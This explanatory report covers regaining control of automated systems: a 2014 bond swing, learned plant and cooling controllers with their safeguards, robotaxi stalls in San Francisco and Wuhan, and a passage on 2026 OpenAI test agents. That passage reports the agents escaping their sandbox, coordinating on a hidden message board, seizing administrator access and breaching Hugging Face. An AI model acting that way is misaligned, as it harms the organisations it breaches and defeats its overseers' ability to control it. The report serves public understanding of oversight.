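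On the morning of 15 October 2014, slightly disappointing retail sales figures led investors to buy bonds, an ordinary reaction that lowered yields (the return a buyer earns at the current price). At 9:33, an hour after the figures came out, bond prices shot up and came back down within 12 minutes with no apparent news, according to *Joint Staff Report*, a set of slides by Carpenter, Chaboud and other officials who worked on the inquiry. Over the whole day, the yield on ten-year bonds moved across a range of 0.37 percentage points but closed only 0.06 points below its opening level.

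The U.S. Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015) appeared nine months after the 2014 swing. It was written by staff from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the SEC and the CFTC, who, according to the Treasury, had access to non-public data from the markets for both bonds and bond futures. They described record trading volumes and a shortage of willing buyers and sellers during the swing, but their analysis "did not reveal a clear, single cause of the price movement" (quoted by the law firm Proskauer).

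Investigators of the 2010 crash could at least point to one very large order. More agencies spent longer investigating the 2014 swing and found nothing comparable. They may have missed something, or it may be that no single trader or program caused the swing. In that case, a regulator that wants to prevent a repeat has no one to punish and no fault to correct.

### The consolidated audit trail

As a longer-term remedy for its missing data, the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail in late May 2010, three weeks after the crash. This would be a single record of orders and trades in US stocks and options. Berman said that with such a record he could have given his speech a few months earlier.

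Building the system took far longer than the inquiry, which had been completed without it. In 2012 the SEC adopted a rule that made the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body responsible for creating the system, and it approved their plan in 2016. Brokers did not begin sending data until June 2020, ten years after the crash. The system has since replaced some older audit trails, and CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* describes it as the only comprehensive source of its kind, crucial to investigations of insider trading and market manipulation.

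By 2025 the cost and ownership of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) were in dispute. The law firm Katten reports that annual costs had grown from an estimated $55.8 million to more than $248 million. The SEC (2026) attributes part of the increase to much heavier trading than it had expected. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The SEC then approved a two-year interim arrangement. Conservative critics objected to the collection of investors' personal data, and the SEC ended it. Ending it, along with other changes, helped cut projected annual costs by over $100 million.

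In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether it should keep the audit trail. On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to keep it but take direct control, repealing the 2012 rule and funding the system with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would continue to report substantially the same information. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* notes that the system had 29 owners, which the SEC thought had made it hard to run. The proposal would also extend some clock synchronisation requirements to the exchanges for the first time. Unsynchronised clocks had made it hard to work out the order of events in the 2003 blackout.

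Even under the SEC's control, the audit trail would cover only stocks and options. It would have saved Berman's colleagues much of their three months, but it would not have covered the E-mini, which is a futures contract, or the 2014 swing, which took place in government bonds and bond futures.

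## AI controllers in chemical plants and data-centre cooling

A learned controller has no human-written rules for an investigator to consult, unlike the alarm software that failed in Ohio in 2003 and the program that sold E-minis in 2010. In two prominent examples, learned controllers run a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant and the cooling of Google's data centres. Nearly everything public about them comes from the companies that built or use them, so the savings and safety records below are company claims.

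### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber. Its plant in Yokkaichi produces butadiene, one of the raw materials, in a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. Butadiene and the substances mixed with it boil at similar temperatures, so the column needs a steady liquid level and carefully adjusted heat. Some of the heat is waste heat, and the rest comes from steam, which costs money.

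Conventional controllers ran most of the process but could not manage two of the column's valves, because rain, snow or sudden changes in air temperature upset the balance. Operators adjusted both valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 conference report produced with support from Yokogawa, which supplied the AI.

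Yokogawa's algorithm learned on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then compared its behaviour with past operating data, including what it did when problems occurred. If they found a behaviour hard to explain or could not see how it saved energy, they went back to training the algorithm. For the next six months, the controller only made recommendations, and operators typed in the valve settings they accepted.

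On 17 January 2022 the plant let the controller move the valves itself. Yokogawa (2022) reported that it ran for 35 days and that the product met the plant's standards. Some operators found this uncomfortable. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

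ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after about a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) claimed that it used 40 percent less steam than manual control, but this figure covers only the steam used to keep the column's liquid level steady. Yokogawa also said that the same model could stay in use after engineers had modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Its later account describes a new version of the model that was put into use after a shutdown in spring 2022, so it is less certain than Yokogawa first suggested how well the controller works after equipment changes.

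By 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years without model-related problems, an ENEOS manager told the conference.

### Cooling data centres and other buildings

Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind began in 2016 with a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that this cut the energy used for cooling by around 40 percent. Staff complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and they asked whether the system could do it for them.

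In 2018 an AI system was directly controlling the cooling at several data centres. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of different settings and sent back the settings it chose. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, reported that energy savings grew from 12 percent to about 30 percent over nine months. The engineers had restricted the system to a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety.

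DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane later tried a similar system on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that control alternated daily between the AI and the site's ordinary rules for three months. After adjusting for weather and demand, they found that the AI used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Alternating days provides better evidence than a comparison with the previous year, although both trials took place in mild seasons.

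Reviewers disagree about whether Google's system uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the Yokkaichi controller. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) says it does, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it because it lacks a public primary source. Luo and colleagues call their own reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to Google's. Under either label, a trained model picks the settings, which matters more to anyone trying to regain control.

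There is no reliable count of learned controllers in industry. The 2024 review also lists cooling at sites run by the telecoms company TELUS and in a large commercial building in northern Europe. But Luo and colleagues report that most research on reinforcement learning for heating and cooling had tested it only in simulation. A 2021 survey by Yokogawa, which sells the technology, found that 42 percent of 534 decision-makers in manufacturing expected AI to have a significant impact on plant autonomy within three years, but this figure measures expectations, not use. Some owners may also acquire AI without looking for it, because vendors increasingly build it into industrial devices, according to CISA and its partners.

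### How a controller learns

Reinforcement learning requires a description of the current situation (the state), a set of possible actions, and a number that scores the result (the reward). In the building trials, the state was 50 sensor readings and equipment settings. An action was a combination of 12 commands, such as target water temperatures and which machines to run. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over five minutes, so using less energy scored higher. The trained model estimated each action's longer-term result, and the controller usually took the action with the best predicted result.

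A cooling system given only that reward would score best by switching itself off. The designers therefore added 59 limits on actions and 24 on the readings that could result from them. This was slow because building managers can easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to list them all in advance. Some of their limits contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action.

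A learned controller can make a move that no engineer would. In a simple example, a tank must stay below 80°C and has one valve for cooling water. An engineer's rule might open the valve at 75°C and close it at 70°C. A learned controller uses the same thermometer and valve, but loses one point for each unit of water used and 100 points if the tank passes 80°C. When the tank is at 66°C and warming slowly, the controller opens the valve fully.

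The tank is at 66°C, nine degrees too cool for the engineer's rule to open the valve. But in the controller's training, a slow rise from 66°C often came before a surge of heat. Opening the valve early used about 5 units of water in total, and waiting used about 9. The controller therefore estimates a score of −5 for opening the valve and −9 for waiting, so it opens the valve. This is a good decision if a surge is coming, but it wastes water if the thermometer has drifted and the tank is not warming. An operator could not tell which was happening by watching the valve, because it would move the same way in both cases.

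In the building trials, the AI sometimes made the water in one part of the system colder than the ordinary rules would have. The cooling towers used more power as a result, but the chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, saved more than the extra amount. Engineers could explain this after studying it, but they still could not predict the controller's next unusual move.

The controller's policy, which determines the action it takes in each state, is hard to read because it is stored as many numerical weights rather than as a list of rules. The tank controller's software contains no rule for opening the valve at 66°C if the temperature is rising. The controller calculates that choice from the weights, and the same weights also determine what it does at 50°C or 79°C. Engineers cannot list its response to every state either, because 50 readings with only ten possible values each would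 give 10<sup>50</sup> combinations.

Good predictions can also hide a serious fault. An early model in the building trials often failed to account for the effect of its own actions on energy use. The ordinary rules had almost always chosen the same settings, so the model had learned to predict from conditions alone, and its predictions looked accurate. The engineers found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the model's response with what they knew about the equipment. They also retrained the model every day, so anyone investigating a failure would need the version that was running at the time.

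Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among its controller's benefits but does not describe how the explanations work. The engineers' review before the trial gives the claim some support, though only for behaviour they had seen.

### Limits, monitors and proofs

The simplest safeguards don't require anyone to understand the controller. An ordinary program can check each command and block any that would open a valve beyond a fixed point or move it too quickly. Google used two such checks, one in the cloud and another in the data centre's local control system.

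Limits on commands are easy to guarantee because the program can compare two numbers before anything moves. Limits on results, such as a temperature 15 minutes later, depend on a prediction. In the building trials, several neural networks made each prediction, and the controller treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. It rejected an action unless

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average predicted reading, σ is the spread of the predictions, α sets the degree of caution and u is the upper limit. With a limit of 7°C, a prediction of 6.8°C, a spread of 0.2°C and α set to 2, the sum is 7.2°C and the controller rejects the action. This works poorly if all the networks are wrong in the same way, which can happen in conditions that none of them met in training. In the trial for which the team published these results, the AI kept its readings within the limits most of the time, at a rate similar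 to that of the ordinary rules.

A separate safety system provides protection even if these predictions fail. The Yokkaichi plant kept its existing alarms and its interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," the ENEOS manager said in Control Global's report. But a safety system can act only on dangers for which engineers have set a limit, so it may not react to a controller that slowly wears out a pump or spoils the product.

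Another option is a monitor that hands control to a simpler controller before the process reaches a dangerous state. Google's system switched automatically to a neutral state if it broke a safety limit, and did so gradually to avoid a jolt. The controller in the building trials handed control back to the ordinary rules when it had no safe action left. The handover is difficult to time. If the tank in the example goes on warming by one degree a minute for ten minutes after the cooling valve opens, the monitor has to hand over control before the tank reaches 70°C to keep it below 80°C. An earlier handover is safer but gives the learned controller less opportunity to save water.

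Formal verification can prove mathematically that a network will never give a forbidden command for any input in a stated range. Many networks consist of units that either pass on a signal (on) or output zero (off). For any one pattern of on and off units, a program only has to check simple arithmetic. But ten units have up to 1,024 patterns, and 300 units have up to 2<sup>300</sup>, a number with 91 digits. Verification programs can rule out many patterns at once, and researchers have used them to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with a few hundred units.

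How large a network can be verified depends on what is being proved. Proofs about small changes to one particular input can cover much larger networks than proofs about every possible input. Both kinds of proof are about the network's commands, so proving that the tank stays below 80°C also requires an accurate model of the tank. The controller in the building trials would be especially hard to verify because it combined several networks and searched up to 100,000 candidate actions at each step. It also changed every day, so a proof would be out of date within a day.

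Engineers can approximate a controller with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the tank is above 65°C and whether it is warming. They run the controller in many simulated states, record its choices and fit the tree to them. A person can read a small tree, but it won't match the controller exactly. If the controller acts every five minutes, a tree that matches 98 percent of its decisions will differ from it about six times a day, perhaps in the unusual conditions that matter most. Engineers can avoid this problem by running the tree in place of the original controller, because they can then read the rules that control the equipment. The tree usually performs somewhat worse than the original.

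### Returning to manual operation

Staff at Yokkaichi said they were not worried about the AI because they could stop it and return to normal control. For the two valves, however, normal control meant manual control, since conventional automation had never controlled them. Without the AI, operators would have to go back to adjusting the valves every 15 minutes.

If the AI fails at night during a snowstorm, the operator on duty needs to know how far open both valves are and whether the liquid level is rising or falling. It would also help to know what the AI's last adjustments were for. The AI may have opened a valve to prepare for colder air, and returning the valve to its usual position could make the level swing.

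The operator also has to know which sensors to trust. In the building trials, the AI learned to compensate for some slightly inaccurate sensors, but a person taking over would see the uncorrected readings. The effects of the AI's last actions can linger while the operator is running the plant. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours of data after each switch between the AI and the ordinary rules so that one controller's actions would not affect the other's results.

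Taking over from the AI requires skill, which years of relying on it may erode. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration readings or their own senses, and to know what to do when it is wrong. They give no figures for how quickly skills fade. An operator who joined the Yokkaichi team after 2022 may never have routinely adjusted the two valves, and the published accounts do not mention regular practice. The plant's management had welcomed the AI partly because experienced staff, the people best able to take over from it, were retiring.

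In the building trials, the cooling ran on the ordinary rules every other day, so the engineers happened to always have recent proof that the fallback worked. A chemical plant could do something similar by running the column by hand for one shift a month, though it would pay more for steam.

At Yokkaichi, engineers added the AI to a column that people already knew how to run. A company designing a new plant around a learned controller could save money by relying on its quick adjustments and using smaller tanks and fewer operators. If the AI then had to be switched off, the operators might have to shut down the plant, because they would have no older rules to restore, no experience of running it by hand, and less time to react with the smaller tanks.

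Yokkaichi could move some way in this direction without a redesign. The AI keeps the liquid level within about 5 percent of its target, and staff want to reduce that to 2 percent and use AI in the next stage of production too. If that stage comes to depend on a steadier level than people can maintain, manual control will no longer be an adequate substitute.

### Whether AI makes plants safer

Yokogawa argues that its controller improves safety by removing manual inputs, which reduces human error and stress. This is plausible, since a person who adjusts two valves every 15 minutes through a night shift will eventually make a mistake. Staff at the plant also say that one person cannot operate both valves at once the way the AI does.

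There is little evidence to test the argument. Yokogawa has reported stable operation and good product quality, but has not reported a comparison of accidents or near misses with and without the AI. Serious accidents are rare, so four years without one on a single column would be about equally likely whether the AI had slightly raised or slightly lowered the risk.

The AI could also prevent many small errors while leaving people less prepared for a large one. Thapa and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, as one way people lose effective control. They were writing about large general-purpose models, but the same could happen with a valve controller. Operators at Yokkaichi once phoned to ask whether they could switch the AI off. When Yokogawa later asked the team how confident they were in it, they said it was 100 percent reliable.

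### The joint guidance and its legal force

The most detailed official advice on these questions is the guidance that CISA, Australia's cyber agency and their partners published on 3 December 2025. It advises owners to consider whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI, and to test any AI system away from the live plant first. It also advises them to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, set thresholds at which the process returns to non-AI control, and include in their emergency plans how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails. The guidance is firmest about large language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

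The agencies also advise buyers to require vendors to disclose what AI a device contains and to report any sign that it can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Buyers should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and the contract should let the operator switch AI features off.

The document describes every action in it as voluntary and leaves existing legal duties unchanged. An owner can write the recommendations into a contract and hold a vendor to them, but an official cannot use the guidance to order a plant to disconnect its AI. The European Union, by contrast, is making human oversight a legal duty for some high-risk AI systems. The agencies found that international standards for AI mostly concern ordinary business computing, so these standards do not make up for the lack of binding rules.

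CISA's later guidance on operational technology has dealt with access and isolation more than with AI. In April 2026 CISA (2026) and other US agencies issued a guide to "zero trust", the practice of checking every user and device instead of trusting those already inside a network. In May it launched CI Fortify, through which it urges owners of critical infrastructure to prepare to cut their control systems off from outside networks. According to SecurityWeek, owners should be able to keep essential services going for weeks or even months while isolated, and should rehearse switching to manual operation. On 28 July CISA (2026) and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, published a more detailed joint guide to isolating vital systems. ASD's ACSC (2026) calls physical isolation the most effective protection and expects it to trigger manual processes.

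This advice is mainly about cyberattacks, but it also matters for AI control. Google's cooling controller ran in the cloud, and disconnecting a plant from outside networks would cut off a controller like that along with any attacker. An owner who relies on one would have to be able to run the plant without it for weeks, which is much harder than being able to switch the controller off.

CI Fortify is not binding either, but the law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) that it sets a federal baseline companies will find hard to ignore after an incident. Regulators, insurers and courts may ask why an owner did not follow it.

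## Stalled robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan

The operators at Yokkaichi could switch off their controller and adjust the valves by hand, but a robotaxi has no operator on board. If it stops in the middle of a junction, the people nearest to it are its passengers, other drivers and perhaps a fire crew, and the company that can move it may be hard to reach. This happened to many cars at once in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan, in central China, three months later.

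### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic signals. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits until someone replies.

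Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises driverless passenger services. It said that some signals had failed as early as noon, but that the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a city hearing that problems with the cars had begun "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco.

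Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the blackout area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo recorded as needing outside help. The city's transportation authority and some news outlets wrongly reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve the car.

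### How the confirmation requests overloaded

Each request for confirmation was reasonable, because a junction with no working traffic lights is riskier and a second opinion may prevent a crash. Waymo had introduced the check early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. This time, hundreds of cars met the same conditions, followed the same rule and depended on the same group of remote workers.

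A company needs only enough remote operators for the cars requesting help at any one time, usually a small share of the fleet. Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). As an invented example, suppose the operators can answer 60 requests a minute. At 50 requests a minute, cars get an answer almost at once. If a blackout raises the rate to 80, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 20 minutes, 400 cars are waiting, all of them working as designed, and a new request will take nearly seven minutes to be answered.

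Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, pointed out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so the company might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they make fewer requests. This is probably better than hiring more remote staff, but it only helps with power cuts. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks regulators should also demand proof that the fleets can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness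 during crises* (2026) reported both proposals.

### What crews on the street could do

Firefighters could phone Waymo and ask a remote operator to move a car. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy fire chief, told the city hearing in March 2026 that crews couldn't always get through, and that the operator sometimes couldn't move the car. Then the crew had to move it. Dispatchers and other emergency staff called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times during the outage, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

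The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo's own staff or tow trucks handled most of these retrievals, but first responders moved at least two cars. Carroll complained that moving cars turned emergency crews into "default roadside assistance".

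Even the mayor, Daniel Lurie, had to report the stalled cars one by one, by texting Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 5:46 pm he told her that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire. He sent five messages in three hours, with locations across the city, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report reprinted by Mass Transit (2026). Mawakana answered the first reports with a thumbs-up emoji. The two also spoke by phone, but she did not text him that the locations were clear until 8:24 pm, and Lurie still had to ask whether the cars were off the roads. Waymo had suspended the service about two and a half hours before that text.

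### The outage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan without pulling over. Police attributed this to a "system failure", and a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more (Reuters, 2026). Some stood in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

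Passengers could open the doors, but some were reluctant to get out, according to Reuters. Some reportedly stayed inside for up to two hours. AI Directory (2026) gives no source for that figure, but other outlets also describe waits of hours. One passenger said the system cut off his calls each time he pressed the emergency button, and that he phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. The app still showed trips as normal, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

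Police got the passengers out of the cars and reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

The police described "system failure" as a preliminary finding and said their investigation was continuing. Apollo Go's customer service staff told local media that network abnormalities had caused the trouble, according to EVMagz, but Baidu issued no statement on the cause at the time. Outside experts suspected a break in the cars' communication links. *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report of 23 July carried by The Straits Times, said that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), an August report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), described the incident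 as a failure of Apollo Go's cloud system, but it cited only earlier reports, and that explanation remains unconfirmed.

The missing explanation matters to other cities with robotaxis because "system failure" could mean a lost connection or a faulty software update, which require different fixes. If the cars stopped because they lost their connection, they need a way to reach the roadside without one. If a faulty update stopped them, the company needs to test updates on a few cars first.

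### China's freeze on new permits

Apollo Go stopped taking passengers in Wuhan on 1 April. Later that month, three agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis or self-driving trials, according to *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, another Bloomberg report, published in The Straits Times. The agencies told local governments to review their own programmes and monitor safety more closely. The report names only one of the three, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, but Bloomberg also asked the ministries of public security and transport for comment.

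Bloomberg's unnamed sources also said that China had stopped issuing new permits, which prevented companies from adding driverless cars to their fleets, starting new trials or expanding to another city. Reuters said in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* that it could not immediately verify the freeze, but it did report the order for local inspections. Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

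The national review ended in late June, and permits began to return city by city. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Wuhan residents posted videos of Apollo Go cars back on the streets from early July, some with safety drivers inside. By 3 August, about four months after the outage, people could book rides in three districts of the city. The central government is drafting safety rules for highly automated vehicles and their AI.

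### California's data demands and new rules

California responded through two state agencies, the CPUC and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for testing and deploying driverless cars. San Francisco could hold hearings but had little power over Waymo. The CPUC began by asking questions, though it could change, suspend or revoke the company's authorisation, as it had noted in *Resolution TL-19144*.

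On 6 January 2026 a CPUC judge asked how many Waymo cars had stopped during the blackout, for how long, why, and how this had affected emergency services. At a conference three days later, Waymo's representative refused to give the number, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo disclosed the number on 30 January but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future. Its filing left out how long the stops had lasted, and in March its representatives declined to tell the city how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Waymo also argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the CPUC to address in its new rules.

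On 28 April the DMV adopted rules that come closer to giving fire crews what they had lacked. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Local emergency officials can also declare a zone off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. Several of these duties come from a 2024 state law, so the blackout did not prompt all of them. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

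The rules also require companies to report system failures and immobilised cars. They must give the DMV details of an incident within 72 hours, or 24 in priority cases, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. The CPUC separately asked Waymo for more information about how it keeps riders safe during disruptions, and Waymo supplied it in May, according to CPUC (2026).

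On 11 November the DMV restricted Waymo's permit over a different problem, barring the company from the state's freeways and calling its operations there an "imminent hazard". Three cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. An officer swerved in front of that car to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). After the ban, Waymo also halted its freeway service in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

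A week later, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo had previously recalled more than 3,000 cars over a software fault that led some to drive into standing water (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

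### What permits, data and reviews can do

An official can suspend a permit without knowing why a car failed, but a suspension doesn't move a car that has already stopped. In both cities, passengers and emergency crews had to deal with the stalled cars before any regulator acted. A suspension does make another failure less likely, and it gives the company a strong reason to find the cause. In 2023 California regulators revoked the permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise eventually shut down.

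The permit freeze reported in China was broader than that, because it restricted companies that had nothing to do with the outage, but weaker, because it left their existing cars on the road. It kept fleets from growing during the review, so the number of cars that could fail together did not increase. Officials may know much more than they have published, but the government has not said what the review found, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made the cars less likely to fail.

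California's freeway ban was narrower, and it required Waymo to show that it had fixed the problem. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) explains why the DMV might want proof. Waymo had already paused freeway driving in May, issued a recall in June and resumed in July, but its cars entered another construction zone in November. Officials who can't inspect the software may find out that a repair was inadequate only when the cars fail again.

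By demanding data, California obtained a count of the stops in San Francisco and an explanation for them. In Wuhan, the police gave a rough number of cars, but neither Baidu nor the government had published a detailed cause by late July. But California's figures came from Waymo six weeks after the event, and the count does not show which stops delayed an ambulance. Waymo says it cannot always be certain whether a car needed help unless an expert reviews each stop.

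The two-minute order to clear a zone and the manual override would be more useful during an outage, and neither requires officials to understand the software. But the order goes to the company, which has to relay it to the cars, so it may not work if they have lost their connection or are stuck waiting for remote help. The override is then the fallback. According to FindLaw's text of the state law, the override must let police and firefighters immobilise a car or make it move, but someone still has to reach each car. With 100 cars spread over a city's ring roads, that could take hours.

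### The argument from safety

Waymo's main defence is that its cars crash less than human drivers do. In November 2026 it claimed 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries. These are the company's own figures, but other evidence also favours Waymo. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in 2025 as the company added cars. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes in California by 19 November. That count is a poor measure of their safety because Waymo has far more cars on the road than its competitors.

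If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, the cars prevent many injuries, and more people would be hurt if they were kept off the road. But crash rates don't include delays, such as an ambulance losing 40 minutes behind a stationary robotaxi. They also average over millions of mostly ordinary miles, while the danger in a simultaneous failure comes from a few hours when many cars stop together. When traffic signals go dark, human drivers decide for themselves what to do, sometimes badly, whereas robotaxis can all end up waiting for the same office to answer. A stopped car, unlike a halted market, is in other people's way, and some of the caution that helps robotaxis avoid crashes may also make them more likely to block a street.

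The cars' similarity also helps because Waymo can send a fix to its whole fleet, which no one can do with human drivers. But it can only fix failures it has thought of or already seen. A city could hold a drill to learn about the others. Waymo could cut off remote help to some of its cars on a quiet night, and the fire department could see where they stop and how long its crews take to move them.

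## The OpenAI agent breaches of 2026 and how governments learned of them

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into other organisations' computers. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out many steps towards a goal on its own. Bystanders can see a robotaxi stopped in a junction and tell whose it is, but OpenAI took days in one case and weeks in another to realise that its agents were responsible for the breaches. In June, a single agent entered an Australian government website, and the government did not find out until September. In July, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

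### Warnings before the July attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep the agents off the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a few were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

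OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before the attack. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and around the same time an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

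On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server. The next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. Like FirstEnergy's computer staff in 2003, the responders had put a system back into service without fixing the underlying problem. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

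Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings. The company accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response. Until the agents reached other companies' systems, OpenAI was the only organisation that knew anything was wrong, and it could have ended the test at any time.

### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

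From 11 to 13 July the agents broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. They ran their own code there and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended at about the same time, and the attack weakened. Outside investigators do not know why the runs ended. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, which protected its own systems, but the agents were still running inside OpenAI's network.

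Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July agents took over more of OpenAI's research infrastructure and set off another alert, which nobody at first connected with Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials cancelled and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

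Hugging Face's records of the attack also contained the name of an OpenAI server. As in Ohio in 2003, the evidence made sense only when the organisations holding it compared what they had.

OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It told the public on 21 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using the research model's family, but it found another version and shut that down on 29 July. It took OpenAI nine days to find and stop everything it wanted to stop, even though it owned the models and the computers and needed nobody's permission.

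### What outside investigators established

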